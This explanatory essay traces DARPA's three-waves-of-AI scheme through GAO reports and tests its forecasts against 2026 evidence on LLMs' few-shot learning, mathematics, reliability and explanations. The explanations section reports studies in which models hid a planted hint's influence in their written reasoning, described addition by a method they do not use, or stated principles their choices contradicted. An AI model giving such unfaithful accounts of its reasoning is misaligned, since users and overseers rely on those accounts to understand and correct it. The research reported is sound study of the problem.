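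Persons repeated the example to the House subcommittees in June 2018. Anyone who relied on that testimony could reasonably have concluded that third-wave AI was already operating at sea. GAO's 2022 version corrects the mistake by describing a more capable ship, which it presents as a possibility. This ship must handle situations that were not in its training, which is what contextual adaptation was supposed to mean. GAO cites its 2018 report there for the three types but does not mention that the example has changed.

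### Many citations, one source

GAO published the scheme five times between March 2018 and February 2022, but it did not independently judge the scheme sound each time. The testimony summarises the 2018 report. The 2021 framework and the 2022 report both cite it, and the 2022 report, written for senators, describes the three waves as something GAO "previously identified". The 2018 report credits Launchbury, who also served on the task force behind the 2016 plan, so all these documents trace back to one office at DARPA. GAO did send its 2018 draft to the forum's participants and two outside experts. Their review should have caught gross errors, but it missed the error about the ship.

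The scheme spread from a White House plan to a House hearing, a Senate committee and a guide for auditors. These documents are all American, though, and they do not show how many other officials used it. GAO also did not always rely on the scheme for authority. Its 2022 report relies on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up in 2018, for its warning that the country was unprepared, and only on GAO's own earlier work for the three types.

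### The other third wave

Some writers use "third wave" for deep learning, as a paper on human-centred AI did in January 2026. This makes sense if you count periods of enthusiasm for AI instead of kinds of method. The first period came in the 1950s and 1960s, the second with the expert systems of the 1980s, and the third with deep learning. DARPA counts kinds of method, so expert systems belong to its first wave and deep learning to its second.

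The two counts are easy to confuse because both end at three and present the last wave as the exciting one. Someone who learned the historical count and then read GAO's 2019 post would take it to mean that deep learning was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, even though smart speakers already used it. The reverse mistake is harder to notice. A claim that the third wave has arrived may mean only that neural networks are widely used, which Launchbury had already said about the second wave in 2017.

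## How the account compares with deep learning and large language models

Launchbury predicted that machines would come to adapt to context, reason, explain themselves and learn from a few examples. He also claimed that statistical learning would not produce these abilities by itself, so researchers had to "move beyond the simple kinds of calculations we're seeing in this spreadsheet model", as he put it in Technica Curiosa.

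Large language models (LLMs) are a reason to judge these claims separately. An LLM is a neural network that engineers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. It is still a spreadsheet in Launchbury's sense, so if LLMs have the abilities he hoped for, they gained them by a method he thought insufficient.

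Even that would not settle the question of method. A network might build explanatory models during training, in which case Launchbury was right that such models were missing and wrong only about where they would come from. Companies also connect LLMs to search engines, calculators and proof checkers, so a product's success isn't always due to the network alone.

An earlier DARPA programme took the opposite view of method. As the agency describes it in *Deep Learning*, the programme started from the hypothesis that extra layers would let a network find abstract patterns, recognise objects at unfamiliar angles and learn from far fewer examples.

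### Learning from a few examples

Launchbury said a handwriting system needs 50,000 or 100,000 examples where a person may need one or two. LLMs get close to the human figure through in-context learning, which means picking up a task from instructions or examples in the input, without retraining. Take this prompt, in which A and B are arbitrary labels:

> The parcel never came → B
>
> Lovely colour → A
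>
> Two of the cups were broken → B
>
> It arrived a day early →

A current LLM will almost certainly continue with A, although nothing in the prompt explains that A marks a happy customer. At each step the network computes

p(next piece of text | all the text so far).

A mechanism called attention lets the calculation at the last line draw on the lines above it, and the earlier pairings raise the probability of A. If you swap the labels in the first three lines, the network should answer B without any change to its trained numbers.

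Brown, Mann and colleagues made language models' ability to do a task after seeing a few examples widely known in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Their model got 76.9% of two-digit additions right with no worked example and 99.6% with one. A single example is too little to teach addition, so it mostly showed GPT-3 what kind of answer to give. The arithmetic came from its earlier training on about 300 billion word fragments.

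How LLMs compare with a child depends on whether you count their earlier training data. They often need only a handful of examples of a new task, or none, and by that measure Launchbury's forecast came true. If you include the earlier training data, they need far more data than any child gets.

Launchbury named no source for his handwriting example, but his description closely fits *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), by Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum. Their program represented a character as a series of pen strokes. It was given one example each of 20 unfamiliar characters, then had to match a new drawing to the right one. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 8.0% for the best neural network tested.

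*Attentive Recurrent Comparators*, by Shyam, Gupta and Dukkipati, reported an error rate of 1.5% in 2017, the year of the video. Their neural network worked from pixels and had no built-in model of pen strokes, though it had trained on many drawings of other characters. The stroke model could also draw new versions of a character and invent new characters, and Lake and colleagues wrote in 2019 that neural networks had made less progress on those tasks than on recognition. But the task Launchbury described was recognition, which turned out not to need a different kind of model.

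### Reasoning and abstraction

The talk described second-wave systems as having "minimal" reasoning. The strongest evidence that this no longer holds comes from mathematics in 2026. In February, AI models solved over half of ten research-level questions in a challenge called First Proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Mathematicians had picked questions whose answers were unlikely to be in the training data.

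In October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that its model had solved 63% of them in full and special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples; most were proofs or disproofs of general statements. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it produced nothing publishable on roughly nine in ten.

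On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's internal Claude models. It was one of dozens of open problems that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved in a few months (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

Scores on broader tests rose too. Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, in January 2025, when the best model scored 8%. Later models have scored much higher, some with the help of tools. But the exam tests knowledge as well as reasoning, so the mathematics is better evidence on this point.

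None of these results shows whether the network itself reasons or has only memorised many answers. Anthropic's researchers investigated this by looking inside a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025). They asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found internal activity corresponding to "Texas" before it answered "Austin". When they replaced that activity with the pattern for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised the answer to the question, there would have been no intermediate step to replace.

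The same team found that the model planned its rhymes, though they had expected to show that it wrote verse one word at a time, without planning. Before starting a line, the model had activated candidate rhymes such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead, and when they inserted "green", it steered the line towards that word. Prabhakar's slides had defined reasoning as planning and deciding, and this is planning on a very small scale. The method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, but it shows that a stack of layers can carry out a short chain of inference.

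Whether LLMs abstract depends on which of the talk's meanings of "abstract" you choose. If abstracting means carrying knowledge from one domain to another, there is good evidence that they do. A favourite technique of the mathematician Roman Sauer, borrowed from ergodic theory, replaces a geometric space with a different kind of object. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer wrote that two papers using the technique appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses some of the same internal features for "small" and "opposite" in English, French and Chinese.

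If abstraction means creating new meanings, the case is weaker. One of OpenAI's October papers narrowed down where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, six weeks before the full proof. It contains a new technique, but its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. Mathematicians had already posed nearly all these problems. Solving them takes great ingenuity, but that is a different skill from noticing that a new concept is worth defining.

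### Reliability

The talk's description of second-wave systems as "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable" has held up better than the score it gave them for reasoning. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured something very close to this unreliability by giving AI agents the same tasks five times.

Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time. The first solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 on every run. The second has an 80% chance on each task, every time. Their accuracy is identical, so Rabanser and colleagues also calculate a consistency score, the average over all tasks of

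(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs in which the agent solves that task. For the first agent p is always 0 or 1, so it scores a perfect 1. The second scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and its chance of solving a given task five times in a row is only 0.8⁵, or about 33%. You could learn which jobs to give the first agent. Launchbury's complaint was about systems like the second.

The team tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on web research and simulated customer service. Accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only a little, and consistency stayed low for every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the instructions.

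The results on confidence are the most relevant to Launchbury's point. Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely than older models' did. On the web research tasks, however, it was not noticeably better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the customer-service test had only 26 tasks and the newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

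The panda problem also persists. Researchers now train image classifiers to resist such attacks and compare them on a public leaderboard, RobustBench. Its standard test combines four attack methods, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). For everyday photographs, an attack may change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255, which is hard to see.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) ranks seventeen of these hardened classifiers by how well they withstand an attack. The eleven lowest-ranked classifiers labelled 70% to 79% of ordinary pictures correctly and 39% to 54% of altered ones. The best of those eleven lost more than a quarter of its accuracy, falling from 75.0% to 53.6%. This is real progress, since an ordinary classifier gets almost none of the altered pictures right, but these classifiers are still far less steady than people.

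### Explanations

Launchbury wanted a system that could justify the label "cat" by pointing to ears, paws and fur. Any current LLM that accepts images can do this. Researchers distinguish a plausible explanation, which convinces people, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem.

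Addition is a clear example of a model's explanation differing from its computation. When asked how it worked out 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that the network instead used two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. The model had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but it had learned a different way to do it.

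A more common test plants a hint in the question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a particular answer, such as a user's stated opinion. When the hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's written reasoning admitted the hint's influence. The rate of admission ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. In a keyword count, admissions appeared far more often in the models' reasoning than in their final answers, which are what most users read. These percentages depend on the scoring method, since three ways of scoring the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

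In 2017 a blogger objected that people can't report their own visual processing either, so they also come up with their reasons for seeing a cat afterward. The objection works well against the addition example, since few people could say how they know that 6 + 9 is 15. It is weaker against the hint experiments, because a student who copied an answer from a note in the margin can usually say so.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, get around the objection by asking for something more modest: an explanation should help you predict what the model will do next. A model answers a question, for instance whether a patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of avoidable errors that the explanation removes:

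(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions improve from 70% to 79% correct, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations improved predictions more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some self-knowledge.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained this by the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so the men died both times. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have expected it to go straight again.

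### Where language models belong

Launchbury returned to the three waves in a 2023 talk. In the abstract, posted by Galois, he recommends them as a way to understand LLMs and complains that people make "many crazy claims" about such systems. The abstract does not assign LLMs to a wave.

*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, a 2023 paper by Peter Voss and Mlađan Jovanović, puts ChatGPT at the peak of the second wave, which is the obvious place for it if you sort systems by method. The paper also argues that LLMs "fundamentally lack robust reasoning" because they are built on correlations. LLMs' mathematical work in 2026 counts heavily against that claim.

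Their other objection holds up better. Voss and Jovanović (2023) say in *Concepts is All You Need* that an LLM's stored representations do not change while people use it. This is true of the numbers learned in training, but the network also computes a new representation of each word from its context, which is how the parcel example works. What an LLM picks up this way is temporary unless other software saves it and feeds it back in.

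Voss and Jovanović tested this by giving three systems 419 simple facts and then asking them 737 questions. Aigo, a product of Voss's company, scored 89%, Claude 2 scored 35%, and GPT-4, which could hold only 8,000 word fragments at a time, scored under 1%. The test is poor evidence about current LLMs because it used models from 2023 and was run by people with a stake in Aigo. Still, a larger context window postpones the problem of lasting learning without solving it.

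Advocates of scale draw the opposite lesson from the same technology. They usually cite Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their systems, gain a little at first, and then lose to general methods that improve with more computing power. One of its examples is a speech-recognition contest that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, where statistical methods beat systems built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract. On this view, a network with enough data and computing power will learn whatever structure a third wave was supposed to provide.

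The handwriting result and the rise in mathematical ability support Sutton's argument. The reliability results fit it less well, because models improved rapidly over two years but became little more consistent. *The Bitter Lesson* defends more than the second wave. Sutton names two general methods, learning and search, and search drove the chess programs that Launchbury put in the first wave.

Neurosymbolic researchers describe the third wave as the combination of neural networks and rules. In Sheth and Thirunarayan's *The Duality of Data and Knowledge Across the Three Waves of AI* (2021), neural networks handle perception at the lower level, identifying objects and relationships that go into a knowledge graph (a map of entities and the links between them). A rule-based system above them does the reasoning. This design responds to the worry that a network may learn to tell wolves from dogs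 by the snow in the background, and that nobody can inspect the rule it learned. Sheth and Thirunarayan also ask why a machine should rediscover from data what people have already worked out and verified.

Machine-checked mathematics is a good test of their position. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step using fixed logical rules. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October came with a complete Lean proof. The combination of OpenAI's model and Lean is a hybrid of a learned network, a rule-based checker and explicit definitions.

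But here the network writes the reasoning and the rules check it, whereas Sheth and Thirunarayan expected the network to handle perception and the rules to do the reasoning. The network can sometimes find a proof without the checker, too. When OpenAI's Astra model solved ten long-standing math problems in the summer of 2026, it found the arguments first and formalized them afterwards, according to the company's account in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

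The checker supplies the reliability in individual cases that LLMs most lack. If Lean accepts a proof, it doesn't matter how erratic the system that wrote it was. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, but for the October result on the zeta function that statement is nine lines long, while the paper is 199 pages. Most of the tasks Launchbury worried about have no equivalent checker. For example, no set of fixed rules can certify that the baby in the photograph is holding a toothbrush.
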